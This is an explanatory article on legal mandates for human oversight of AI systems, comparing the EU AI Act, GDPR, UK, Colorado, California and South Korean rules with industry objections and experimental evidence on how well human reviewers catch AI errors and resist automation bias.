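# Human-oversight mandates for AI systems: where they protect people, and where they harm privacy, on-device operation and autonomous designs

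## What human oversight means and why requiring it is disputed

A human-oversight mandate is a legal rule that a person must be able to monitor, correct, overrule or stop an AI system, or must review its decisions. The European Union's AI Act contains such a rule, and several US states have recommended their own. Requiring a person to approve every output can protect people when there is time for review, but can endanger them when the system must act immediately. If a hospital uses software to read non-urgent scans, a radiologist can compare each image with the software's finding and correct the report if the two disagree. The check takes perhaps a day and may prevent a wrong diagnosis. A car whose software has detected a pedestrian has to brake much sooner than that. At 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres every second, so if a driver had to approve the braking first, it would come too late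 to help.

Part of the dispute arises because people use "human oversight" to mean quite different arrangements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Oversight is a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when an AI system does a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and its output, and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has chosen these people, trained them and given them a defined role, so someone who just happens to notice an error is not an overseer. Overseers also need enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it.

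Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a reviewer who signs every output without reading it contributes nothing. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to reduce harm: a person can take over when the system fails, spot and override bad outputs, or work with the system so well that the pair does better than either alone.

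Legislators find it easier to require things that an inspector can check. In *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a possible checklist under the AI Act, covering whether the overseer has had adequate training, knows about the tendency to overtrust machines, and has a stop button. As an alternative, they discuss watching overseers at work for a set period and measuring whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly, a test that a company could fail even after completing the checklist.

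### Four forms of oversight

Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", a person must agree before the system's output takes effect. For example, if a hospital uses software that marks possible bleeding on head scans, a radiologist must confirm each finding before it reaches the treating doctors. This gives a person a chance to stop each error, but it also delays correct outputs.

Live monitoring, or "human on the loop", lets the system act by itself while a person watches and can step in. The same software might reorder the queue of waiting scans so that suspected bleeds come first, while a radiologist on duty watches the list and can move a scan back. This is faster, but it works only if the watcher stays alert and any harm unfolds slowly enough to interrupt. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to watching passively for long periods.

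In after-the-fact review, a person checks decisions on appeal or by sampling. A senior radiologist might re-read some of last month's scans, or a bank employee might reconsider a loan refusal because the applicant complained. This kind of review can reverse the refusal, but it can't undo the effects of an untreated bleed.

In institutional oversight, an organisation or regulator approves, tests and audits the whole system instead of checking individual decisions. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the software's performance, and a governance committee can limit its use to certain patient groups. People at this level may never look at a particular patient's scan, but only someone with figures for many patients can see that the software misses more bleeds in one group than in another.

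An organisation can combine these forms, and a policy that calls only for "human oversight" doesn't specify which it means. *Regulating AI* (2026) surveys American state documents that take different approaches. Georgia recommended encouraging both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements, particularly in sensitive sectors. New Jersey directed its agencies to keep people "actively involved" when they use generative AI, a phrase that could cover almost any role. Oregon's committee asked for a framework to determine which uses need a human in the loop at all, which is probably the more useful question.

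### The case for a mandate

Supporters of mandatory oversight start from the ways AI systems fail. Performance can decline as conditions drift from those in the training data, attackers can manipulate the inputs, and an unfamiliar situation can produce a wrong answer without warning. A person who has other information, such as a patient's history or a conversation with an applicant, may notice something the system cannot detect. People can also judge whether an outcome is unfair or degrading, which accuracy scores don't measure. Gaube and colleagues describe the AI Act's oversight requirement as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards are in place.

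A mandate also keeps somebody answerable. The media scholar Gondwe (2026) observes in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that the harm from an AI system may be spread across several companies, data sources, software tools and human decisions, which makes it hard to tell where responsibility begins or ends. The company that developed the system (the provider) can blame the organisation that uses it (the deployer), and the deployer can blame the software. If the law requires a named overseer with the authority to refuse an output, an injured person and a court can at least start with that overseer when working out who is responsible.

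Another argument for human oversight is that it gives people a way to appeal. Someone who loses a job opportunity or a benefit because of an automated decision can explain to a human reviewer a fact that the form had no field for. This argument holds even if reviewers are no more accurate than the system on average, provided they listen and have the power to change the result. Average accuracy is also a bad measure of a stop button's value, because a person able to shut a system down may do nothing useful for years and then prevent a disaster.

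All this might justify oversight as good practice without justifying a law. The reason to require it is that the people who bear the risk seldom choose the system, while the deployer saves money by cutting the review. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Without a requirement, some deployers would keep a reviewer for appearances but give them no time to read.

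The same incentive worries critics who think that mandates protect people too little. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) reports the concern that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems. An organisation could appoint a reviewer, declare its system safe, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. How often this happens depends on how well reviewers perform in practice, and much of the evidence on their performance is discouraging. These critics want stronger safeguards, whereas the technology companies complain that a reviewer makes the outcome worse in some settings.

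### The objections from Google and CCIA

The clearest statement of that complaint is the last of the twelve points in Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, which warns regulators against relying too much on human oversight. The document is undated, but *Googles New AI Regulation Recommendations*, from Weights & Biases, treated it as newly released in April 2023. Google accepts that prior approval may make sense for critical medical diagnoses that are not urgent, but it names four possible harms for other uses.

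Review can slow the output. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per item, a service that produces 10,000 items an hour needs more than 80 reviewers working at once to avoid a growing backlog. Review can also reduce privacy, because more people see sensitive data. A filter can sort private messages without any employee reading them, unless an employee has to check its decisions.

Google's third objection is that reviewers can lower accuracy if they lack expertise or are more biased than the system. Suppose a hypothetical system gets 20 of every 1,000 outputs wrong. A reviewer corrects half of those errors (a catch rate of 50%) but also changes 2% of the correct outputs to wrong ones (a wrongful-override rate of 2%). The reviewer removes 10 errors and adds about 20, so the total rises to about 30. If the same reviewer checks a worse system, with 200 errors in every 1,000 outputs, the total falls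 to 116. A rule requiring review may therefore make sense when a product is new but stop making sense as the product improves, because the reviewer can begin to add more errors than they remove.

The last objection, as in the emergency brake example, is that review could put people at risk by delaying automated safety overrides. Elsewhere in the document, Google adds that stopping an automated process, or handing control to a human partway through, can sometimes create more serious risks than letting it continue. For those cases, Google prefers early checks for anomalies and established procedures for putting things right.

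These objections rest on the view that an AI system should be compared with the way people do the task now. Google wants regulators to make this comparison, and argues that it may be irresponsible not to use an imperfect system that does better than current practice at a life-saving task. This argument is strong when the only question is how many errors occur. It is a much weaker reply to arguments about appeal and accountability, because a person wrongly refused a loan gains little from hearing that refusals are more accurate overall.

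The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) takes a similar position. CCIA (2024) attached its June 2023 white paper, *Understanding AI*, to its comments on Taiwan's proposed AI law. In the white paper, it calls human supervision appropriate in high-risk uses such as medical diagnostics, but sees "little or even no need for human review" in lower-risk ones such as video games and content moderation. Few people would insist on a reviewer for a video game, but content moderation is a more doubtful example because a user whose account is wrongly removed can lose an audience or an income, even if the mistake is minor for the platform.

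Both organisations have a commercial interest in the answer. Google sells AI systems, and a review requirement adds to the cost of using them. CCIA represents companies that do the same, and its members included Amazon, Facebook and Google in January 2021, so the two documents are hardly independent opinions. Google also says only that its four harms could happen and gives no figures for how often they do. Still, researchers who favour oversight agree with much of the criticism. Gaube and colleagues accept that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases, that it can raise privacy problems when it covers people's conversations with AI in healthcare, and that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of many interacting AI agents.

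Google's position has become more specific but has not changed much. *Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI* (2020) says that human intervention can increase accountability or introduce errors, depending on the context. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) supports "meaningful human oversight in critical employment decisions" and proposes a form of institutional oversight, annual independent audits for the developers of the most advanced models. For everyday applications, it would mostly apply existing law, amended in places. Gondwe warns that Google is not a neutral observer and that the 2026 paper's approach gives little attention to gradual, routine harms, but thinks lawmakers should take the proposals seriously. It seems right to treat the earlier objections the same way, as reasons to ask which form of oversight suits which system rather than to have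 no oversight.

### On-device systems and autonomous designs

Two kinds of system fit badly with the usual model of oversight, in which a trained employee monitors the system from a screen. The first is the on-device system, which runs on the user's own phone, car or appliance and need not send data to a server. A phone can suggest the next word, sort photographs by face or screen calls for fraud entirely locally. Such a system may have nobody in a position to oversee it. Gaube and colleagues list what makes monitoring possible, including system logs, telemetry (data that a device reports about its own operation) and access to inputs and outputs. If the phone sends none of this, the provider's staff have nothing to monitor. The only person present is the user, who can ignore a suggestion or switch the feature off but has no training in how the system fails and no organisation to report to.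 The provider can still test the software before release and correct it through updates. But to let an outside reviewer examine individual decisions, it would have to collect data that the design had kept on the device, often to protect the user's privacy.

An autonomous design is a system built to act without a person's decision, often to prevent human error. Automatic emergency braking exists because drivers look away or react late. An automated insulin system can adjust the dose at night, while the wearer sleeps. These designs leave no moment when a person could usefully decide, and sometimes no person would decide better than the machine. A legal duty to add a human decision may bring back the mistakes that the engineers set out to prevent. Many on-device systems are not autonomous in this sense, since a phone can wait for its owner to confirm a name on a photograph. Some autonomous designs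 also run away from the user's device, such as a bank's fraud filter that can block a payment within a second from a distant data centre. Automatic emergency braking is both autonomous and on-device, which makes prior approval and remote monitoring hard to apply. People can still set its limits in advance, test it before sale and investigate crashes and false alarms afterwards.

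## What the laws require

Lawmakers writing a human-oversight mandate have to decide what triggers the duty, who the overseer must be, what that person must be able to see and do, when they act, and what the company has to prove. They have made these choices very differently. For example, an employer might use software to rank job applicants, with a manager who picks from the top of the list. In the EU, the AI Act will generally cover the software whatever the manager does, because recruitment is a high-risk use. EU privacy law gives people a right to have a person reconsider an automated decision, but that right may not apply if the manager really made the choice. Colorado will presume that the ranking influenced the manager. California's rules will not cover the software if the manager understood the ranking, considered other relevant information and was free to disagree.

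### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, public benefits, policing and border control. The second covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a third-party safety check before sale, as with lifts and medical devices. The Act would not normally require oversight of a film recommender or a spam filter.

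Article 14 sets out the duty of human oversight. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems with suitable controls and displays, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

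Article 14(3) requires oversight to match the system's risks, degree of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a company that sells exam-marking software might build in a warning for unusual answers and also instruct schools to have a teacher re-mark a sample.

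Article 14(4) is the most concrete part. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it
- interpret the output correctly
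- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last two words matter for systems that nobody can simply switch off. If software controls the pressure in a gas network, stopping it abruptly could cut off gas to homes, so the stop button might instead have to return the valves to fixed settings.

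Only Article 14(5) comes close to requiring prior approval. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. However, EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

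For every other high-risk system, Article 14 requires that a person be able to oversee the system, but not that anyone approve each output. An exam board could release thousands of automated marks without a teacher's signature and still comply, provided that trained staff could monitor the marking, correct a mark and halt the process. Google's objection that review slows a system down is therefore weaker against Article 14 than against a rule requiring prior approval. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could satisfy much of paragraph 4 with a good manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, much like the checklist that Langer, Lazar and Baum described.

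Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Deployers who control the input data must make sure it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. They must also keep any system logs that are under their control. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when a system makes or helps make a decision about them.

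The deployer remains free to organise its own staff, so a bank can choose whether one overseer watches two systems or twenty. The requirement that overseers have authority limits that freedom somewhat, because a clerk who needs a manager's permission to reject a score can't really override it. Private users, including people who use AI on their own phones, have none of these duties and are not legal overseers. The Act's amended definition of "deployer", which appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity.

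To prove compliance, the provider must describe the oversight measures in its technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment before sale. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself. A large company that breaches its duties as provider or deployer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Later dates and exempt products

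No company has to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that deadline, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers explained in the preamble that technical standards and national assessment arrangements had arrived late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

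The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they weaken a related duty. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must support its development but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An overseer of a high-risk system still needs the training that Article 26 requires, but colleagues who use the system's output may know less about it.

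The regulation also narrows the meaning of "safety component", and with it the range of products that need oversight. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that serves solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or automation, in ways unrelated to safety, doesn't qualify. In a lift, software that detects a person caught in the doors would be a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times probably wouldn't. However, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever its provider intended. The waiting-time software would therefore be a safety component if a fault in it could send the lift off with its doors open.

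Some product laws may partly displace Article 14. For products covered by Section A of the Act's Annex I, which include lifts, toys and medical devices, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements are affected.

Cars and aircraft belong to Section B, along with trains, ships' equipment and farm vehicles. These products have their own approval systems. Osborne Clarke's text shows that only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in them, and Article 14 is not one of them. When the Commission writes detailed rules on AI under the vehicle and aviation laws, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, so those rules could still impose an oversight duty adapted to braking or flight control. The exemption covers only the AI in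 the vehicle. A haulage firm that uses AI to evaluate its drivers' performance is using a high-risk employment system, so Articles 14 and 26 will apply.

### Decisions about individuals in the EU and the UK

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has included a narrower mandate since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is a refusal of credit. Article 22 applies only when no human makes the decision, so it can cover scoring software at one bank but not the same software at another bank where an employee decides.

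An organisation may take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In practice, this often means that someone reviews the decision afterwards if the person asks. The GDPR also requires the organisation to show that it complies.

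For several years it was unclear how the law applied when one company calculated a score and another formally made the decision. The EU Court of Justice answered that question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, but it gave her only general information and treated the rest as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that the bank, not the agency, had made the decision.

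The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant had a poor score. The court reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted, the applicant couldn't get detailed information about the score, because the bank wouldn't have it and the agency would have no duty to provide it. The court didn't specify how heavily a recipient must rely on a score, so a lender that weighs it against several other documents may still fall outside the article.

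The UK inherited Article 22 but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted into the UK's version of the GDPR. These articles have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

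Article 22B keeps strict limits on automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations may generally automate other significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C, which require them to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK has moved from restricting automated decisions towards allowing them with review afterwards. This makes the threshold for meaningful human involvement more important, because an organisation that can show such involvement doesn't have to provide the Article 22C safeguards.

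In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that a person's mere presence in the process does not meet that threshold. The finding doesn't bind companies or courts, but ministers could give it legal force because Article 22D allows them to specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

### Colorado and California

Whether Colorado's law applies depends on how much an automated system's output influenced a decision, even if a person made the decision. The state's first attempt, passed in 2024, never took effect. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, repealed and replaced it. Developers must give deployers documentation, and deployers must give consumers notices and explanations. The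 Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

The law covers technology that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output, if that output "materially influences" a decision about something important, such as a job, a home, a loan, insurance or health care. According to *A view from DC*, an IAPP column (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law firm Proskauer lists several exclusions, including calculators, spell-checkers and some tools that only summarise, translate or organise information. Excluding summarising tools may cause trouble, because a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification can affect the outcome as much as a low score.

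The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends something about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. If a manager saw a candidate's score, the employer therefore can't just point out that the manager made the choice, but has to produce evidence that the score didn't materially influence it.

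Under the rules, such evidence might show that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had enough time, authority and subject expertise to do so. A record of decisions that went against the software also helps. In Rule 6.3's example, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it by documenting the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on the list.

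When a decision covered by the law goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send an explanation. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which preceded the final version, required this explanation to describe the role of any human reviewer. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells a rejected applicant that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. The applicant can also ask for a person to review the decision. Staney reports that the deployer must then confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist" in it. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes that the rules also set out when a company can decline to hold a review.

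It is uncertain when these requirements will have practical effect. As of early December 2026, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in court, and a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but have a higher threshold. They are part of the state's privacy law and apply only to businesses whose revenue or data use exceeds certain levels. They cover a system if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a reviewer who understands the output well enough to use it, weighs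 it alongside other relevant information, and has the power to settle or alter the result on that basis.

If the business can't meet this test, it must tell people in advance that it will use the system and explain any human role. It must also let them either opt out in favour of another process or appeal to a reviewer who can overturn the decision. There are exceptions, including one for some hiring and admissions tools that only assess a person's ability to perform and don't unlawfully discriminate.

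### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is triggered in a similar way to the EU's law but is far less detailed. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, health care, transport, hiring and lending. Under Article 34, businesses that develop or offer these systems must arrange for people to manage and supervise them, manage risks, protect users, plan how to explain results as far as is technically feasible, and keep documents showing what they have done.

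The Act has no detailed list of abilities like the one in Article 14(4) of the EU law. A company can therefore choose a form of oversight that suits its product, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether that oversight is adequate. Fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a company that neglects supervision would normally face one only after ignoring an order to correct the problem. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

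| Law | What triggers the duty | Who the overseer must be | What they must be able to see and do | When they act | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk system | A competent, trained person with authority and support | Understand the system's limits, interpret and override outputs, stop the system | While the system is in use; before any action on a remote biometric match | Documentation and a conformity assessment |
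| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision by automated processing alone | Someone acting for the organisation | Hear the person's view and reconsider | Usually afterwards, on request | That an exception applies and safeguards exist |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Someone acting for the organisation | Consider representations and reconsider | Afterwards, on request | That safeguards exist or the involvement was meaningful |
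| Colorado, SB 26-189 | An output that materially influences an important decision | To rebut the presumption: someone with time, authority and expertise | Examine substantial information besides the output | During the decision; again on request after an adverse one | Evidence of independent review, if the company denies material influence |
| California's automated decision rules | A significant decision without human involvement | Someone who can interpret the output and change the decision | Analyse the output and other relevant information | During the decision; otherwise on appeal, unless people can opt out | That involvement met the three-part test, or that people had an opt-out or appeal |
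| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 34 | A high-impact system | No detailed qualifications in the Act | Manage and supervise the system | Not specified | Documents recording the measures taken |

### The token reviewer

A law that applies only to decisions without human involvement gives companies a reason to add a person who does almost nothing. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 loans a month. If a clerk spends 20 seconds confirming each refusal, the lender pays for about 56 hours of work. If that counted as a human decision, the applicants would lose their Article 22 right to have someone reconsider the refusal. They would be worse off than with no reviewer, because the clerk wouldn't correct enough mistakes to make up for losing that right.

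In 2018 guidance, the EU's data protection authorities warned that organisations can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The SCHUFA ruling closes part of the gap by treating the score as the decision when a bank relies heavily on it. The UK and California have written a quality test for human involvement into law. Under all these approaches, someone still has to find out what the reviewer actually did, and a rejected applicant is badly placed to do that.

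The AI Act mostly avoids the problem because its rules depend on what a system is used for. Recruitment software remains high-risk even if a conscientious manager makes every decision. A provider can still argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk because, for example, it only performs a preparatory task for a human decision. But the Act doesn't allow this argument for systems that profile people, so providers of software that evaluates and ranks job applicants could rarely use it.

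Colorado's presumption is the most direct answer, since the employer holds the evidence and now has to produce it. The Attorney General's office considered making the presumption easier to overcome. Its August draft offered two versions, and Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged the second easier for companies to satisfy. Business groups wanted the presumption weakened further. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption and complained that the state had published no estimate of the cost of complying. CCIA (2026) asked the state instead to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a human "retains full decision authority", even if that person refers to the output.

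The complaint about cost is reasonable, particularly for small employers, whom Colorado doesn't exempt. But CCIA's proposal would bring the loophole back, because a manager may have full authority to reject a chatbot's ranking and never use it. Granting that authority is free, while providing time and independent information costs the company money. Staney points out that employers bought these tools so that recruiters could get through candidates faster, and that Colorado now treats that speed as evidence against the employers.

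Under the Colorado test, decisions that contradict the software help an employer's case, so a manager might overrule some good recommendations just to build a record. An employer could also collect time sheets and signed statements that look the same whether or not anyone thought about the candidate. It would be better to hide the score until the manager has reached a provisional view, which would at least make the first judgment independent. Even honest records show only that the manager had a fair chance to disagree. A manager with an hour for each candidate and full authority to overrule the software may still fail to notice when its score is wrong.

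## How often a reviewer catches a mistake

Five things must happen for that manager to correct a wrong score. First, the error must be visible, which it isn't if the software misreads a date on an applicant's CV but displays only a final score. The manager must then look at the case, recognise that the score is wrong, have the time and authority to change it, and replace it with a better judgment. If each step succeeded nine times out of ten, the manager would correct only 59% of the wrong scores.

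Most experiments on reviewers test whether people recognise an error, which is the step that a law can do least to guarantee.

### When review lowers the error rate

Three numbers determine whether review reduces errors: the system's error rate (*e*), the reviewer's catch rate (*d*) and the reviewer's wrongful-override rate (*f*). The errors that remain after review are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer added:

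error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if the result is lower than *e*, which happens when

*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

The table shows how a hypothetical reviewer who catches 40% of errors and changes 2% of correct outputs to wrong ones would affect 1,000 outputs from three systems.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
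|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 4.8% (break-even) | 48 | 19 | 19 | 48 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

Review cuts the first system's error rate from 10% to 7.8% but raises the third system's from 1% to about 2.6%. The third system makes only ten errors in 1,000 outputs. The reviewer corrects four of them but introduces errors into 2% of the 990 correct outputs, which adds about 20.

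For an accurate system, avoiding wrongful overrides therefore matters more than catching more errors. Doubling this reviewer's catch rate to 80% would lower the break-even point from 4.8% to 2.4%, while cutting their wrongful overrides from 2% to 0.5% would lower it to 1.2%.

The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. For example, a radiologist might find cancers that the software missed but also send some healthy patients for another scan. If each error the reviewer removes would have done ten times as much harm as each error they add, multiplying *d* by ten in the break-even formula accounts for the difference. The break-even point then drops to about 0.5%, so the same reviewer is worth having even for the system with a 1% error rate.

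If the added errors are ten times worse, the break-even point rises to 33%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives an example of how bad a wrongful override can be. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot down the plane, Iran Air Flight 655.

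The formula also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but both vary with the reviewer's behaviour. A suspicious reviewer tends to catch more errors but also to overturn more correct outputs. A reviewer who has seen a system get hundreds of cases right may stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. A catch rate measured on a poor system may therefore be too high for a good one.

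For some tasks, nobody can measure these rates because there is no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses hiring, where the provider may have built one statistical definition of fairness into the software, while under EU discrimination law each case depends on its context. If the overseer accepts a ranking that treats women worse, a lawyer and a statistician may disagree about whether the overseer missed an error.

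### How strongly wrong advice affects people

Research on mammography provides evidence of automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked. The radiologists also saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made it wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

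Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the AI's suggestion was right, but in only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The 40% catch rate in the worked example is therefore not especially pessimistic.

Roy and colleagues also describe an experiment led by Gaube, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Clinicians were less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried, so some automation bias may just be the ordinary habit of trusting a colleague's opinion.

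An average can hide large differences between reviewers. In another study that Roy and colleagues cite, Povyakalo and others examined older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers. A hospital that assigned its best readers to oversee this software would have benefited least from it.

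### Which errors people notice

How often reviewers catch a mistake depends heavily on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they could control which were wrong and why. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite the experiment in discussing automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts advised on.

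Each participant saw ten report tables, each with the AI's figure and the question "Is this correct?" The first three were either all right or all wrong, to test whether first impressions mattered. The researchers scored participants on the other seven, four of which contained an error.

Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of errors in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. One figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways to count the emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it, so the wrongful-override rate for that table was 79%. People seem to be good at proofreading AI output but much worse at judging whether it makes sense.

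Overall, participants judged about two-thirds of the seven figures correctly. Someone who accepted every figure would have scored 43%, so review was clearly useful. But the supposed AI was wrong more than half the time, an error rate far above the break-even point for almost any reviewer. The experiment doesn't show whether the same people would have helped with a system that was wrong once in a hundred cases.

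Beck and colleagues also varied how much work a correction took. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants did, so they missed more errors but also overturned fewer correct figures. Accuracy was about the same in both groups (68%, against 66% for the others). A review screen that takes one click to accept but a paragraph of justification to reject therefore gives staff a reason to accept.

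A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was small or because people were already trying. Errors in the first three tables didn't make participants more alert to later ones either. But people who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

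### Whether reviewers prevent discrimination

Protecting fundamental rights is one of the main purposes of Article 14, but an unfair recommendation is harder to recognise in a single case than a wrong number, which a reviewer can compare with its source. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

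The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. They then trained two kinds of AI system to predict how well these "applicants" would do. The generic version used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The fair version left out both.

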